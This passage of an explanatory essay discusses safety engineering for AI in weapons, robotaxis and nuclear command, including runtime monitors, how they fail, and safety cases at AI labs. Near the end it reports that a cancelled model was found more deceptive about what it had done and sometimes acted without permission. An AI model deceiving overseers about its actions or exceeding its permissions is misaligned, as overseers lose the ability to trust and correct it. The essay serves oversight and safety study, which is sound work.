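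She therefore wants countries to build physical test ranges for military AI and agree on standard tests. This matters more for weapons than for cars, because remote staff still help driverless cars, but many weapons act too quickly for that. She wants people to exercise their judgement before a weapon goes into use, through "meaningful human certification", a phrase that also appears in the full title of her 2019 article *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*.

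Testing on a range would find many faults, but it could not provide the confidence that engineers expect in aviation. Critical systems may need a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, an example Bloomfield and Rushby give. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 340 years with a thousand guns running day and night. Aviation engineers instead rely heavily on understanding how their software works, and nobody understands a large neural network that well. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that critical systems need different methods, because applying everyday ones with more effort is not enough.

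Leveson goes further for the most dangerous systems and would exclude AI from nuclear command, control and communications, using as little software there as possible. In one of her examples, a Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft ahead to fire a dummy missile in a planned test. Apparently nobody knew that the software would choose another missile if the selected one was in a bad position. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software fired a live missile instead. Everything had worked as designed, and the software caused the problem without learning from data.

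Leveson accepts that keeping systems this simple may mean giving up some functions. She doubts that engineers can keep software out of critical nuclear functions in future, so she also wants better methods of hazard analysis, such as STPA. But even with those methods, she sees no prospect of making AI trustworthy enough for these functions.

Cummings considers a ban on AI in weapons impractical because the same technology runs in household devices and aircraft route planners. That is a good reason not to ban the technology, but an army can still exclude a particular use of it. The Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines without banning explosives. Cummings also points out that some countries have not joined that treaty, which is a more serious objection to an international ban. Even without an international ban, a country can keep AI out of its own nuclear command system on the grounds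 that its engineers can't show that the AI is safe.

Her position is also closer to Leveson's than it first appears. She calls generative AI "highly unsuitable" for weapons, and one of her 2025 papers is titled *Prohibiting Generative AI in Any Form of Weapon Control*. Some of her evidence is out of date, including problems with GPT-4 and a test, from a paper first published in 2022, in which the best result for spatial reasoning was 53 per cent. Newer models are much better at mathematics and many other tasks, but a better average score doesn't show what a model will do in the rare situation where a mistake kills someone.

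Dobbe would base the decision to use AI on the hazard analysis, which may show that engineers shouldn't use it at all. The National Academies are more hopeful about combining machine learning with safety engineering. They found that the two fields have different methods, standards and cultures, and very little contact. A machine learning team might celebrate a detector that makes 20 per cent fewer errors, while a safety engineer would want to know whether the remaining errors all involve wheelchair users. The National Academies want the two groups to do research together. They also warn that machine learning researchers seem ready to enter dangerous fields without examining all the risks.

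Bloomfield and Rushby suggest settling such disagreements by asking how much harm a bad decision could do before anyone notices, and whether they could recover from it. A robotaxi company can detect a sharp rise in injuries within days and take its cars off the road. Careful testing followed by a limited launch can be reasonable there, although withdrawing the cars doesn't undo the injuries already caused. A mistaken nuclear launch leaves no chance to limit the harm in this way, so exclusion is the better policy. The sentry gun falls between these cases. An army could justify testing it on an empty strip of desert long before it could justify using it beside a village.

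### A simple monitor around a learned component

Engineers often look for a compromise between excluding a learned component and trusting it. They let it do the difficult work, but put a simple, thoroughly checked program, called a runtime monitor or guard, between it and the brakes or trigger.

In the driverless taxi, the learned software would propose a path and a speed several times a second. The monitor would get the distance to the nearest object ahead from a separate radar and calculate whether the car could still stop in time. If the car was about to come too close, the monitor would reject the proposal and brake.

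At 50 km/h, a car travels 13.9 metres every second. Suppose it takes half a second to start braking and then loses 6 metres per second of speed every second. Its stopping distance is:

13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² ÷ (2 × 6) ≈ 7 + 16 = 23 metres

Engineers can write this rule down, read every line of the program and test it thoroughly, so the monitor has a realistic chance of meeting even the highest level of rigour.

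Bloomfield and Rushby recommend monitors when an answer is hard to produce but easier to check. In a nuclear plant, engineers can protect the core with limits on a few measurements, such as temperature, pressure and flow, without a detailed model of everything inside it. A driverless car is a fairly good candidate too, because it is much easier to check that the road ahead is clear than to plan a route through traffic.

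The sentry gun is harder to monitor. A monitor could easily check that the gun was pointing at the permitted strip of ground, that the time was between midnight and four, and that the commander's authorisation was still valid. It could not easily check whether a person in the strip was an attacker, because that is the same difficult problem the classifier was built to solve. The monitor would therefore protect people on the road, but not a farmer who had wandered into the strip.

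Dobbe lists four things that any controller needs, and a monitor can fail for lack of any of them:

| What the monitor needs | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The right goal | Its rule protects people in front of the car but not someone underneath it |
| The ability to act | It detects a mistake after the gun has fired |
| Information about the situation | Mud covers the radar as well as the camera |
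| An accurate model | It assumes that the road is dry |

The last failure can be serious even when the program contains no errors. On a wet road, the car might slow by only 4 metres per second every second and need 31 metres to stop. If the monitor started braking only when the person was 23 metres away, it would be working exactly as its designers intended, but the car would still be travelling at about 29 km/h when it reached her.

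Engineers may also overestimate how much a monitor adds. If the detector and the radar each miss one person in 1,000, and their failures are unrelated, both will miss only one person in a million. But if the radar misses one in ten of the people whom the detector misses, the combined rate is one in 10,000, 100 times higher. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that such diversity improves reliability, but warn that it is very difficult to show by how much.

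Braking can also cause harm, as when driverless cars braked and were hit from behind. This gives engineers a reason to make the monitor less sensitive, as Uber's engineers did when they delayed emergency braking in the Tempe test car. Dobbe draws on Leveson's observation that systems tend to drift towards higher risk, especially when a company is under pressure to cut costs. Reviewers should therefore treat the monitor's settings as safety requirements and record who changes them.

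A monitor also needs a safe fallback. Stopping is usually a good one for a car, but an aircraft can't stop in the air. Pulling over was the wrong fallback in the Cruise accident, and Cummings notes that driverless cars have no sensors to detect someone underneath them. MCAS on the 737 MAX was also a relatively simple program, and its intervention endangered the aircraft when its angle sensor gave a wrong reading.

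Correct commands can still be unsafe if they arrive in the wrong order. Leveson describes an analysis of a missile defence system in which "Fire Enable" and "Fire Disable" travelled through different channels. A delayed "Fire Enable" could arrive after "Fire Disable" and leave the launch station ready to fire at a friendly target. So although a monitor can be much simpler than the component it limits, engineers still have to analyse the two together.

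### What AI laboratories have borrowed

AI laboratories have started to use some of these practices for training general-purpose models. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documents before developers continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which one of the most capable models learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. According to a Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team must write a dissenting report, and the training team must respond to it. Each senior leader reviewing the case can also veto the run, and training stops automatically if nobody responds to a priority safety alert in time.

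OpenAI also cancelled the release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and sometimes went ahead without asking permission. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that models now need a safety review before each new stage of development and use. The cancelled release is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can change a decision, but the leaders with a veto still work for the company whose model they are judging. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose independent auditors with access to confidential information, whose findings would lapse when the system changed too much. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, explains that OpenAI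 has asked for mandatory national safety rules. Such rules could give outside reviewers the kind of backing that regulators provide in aviation.
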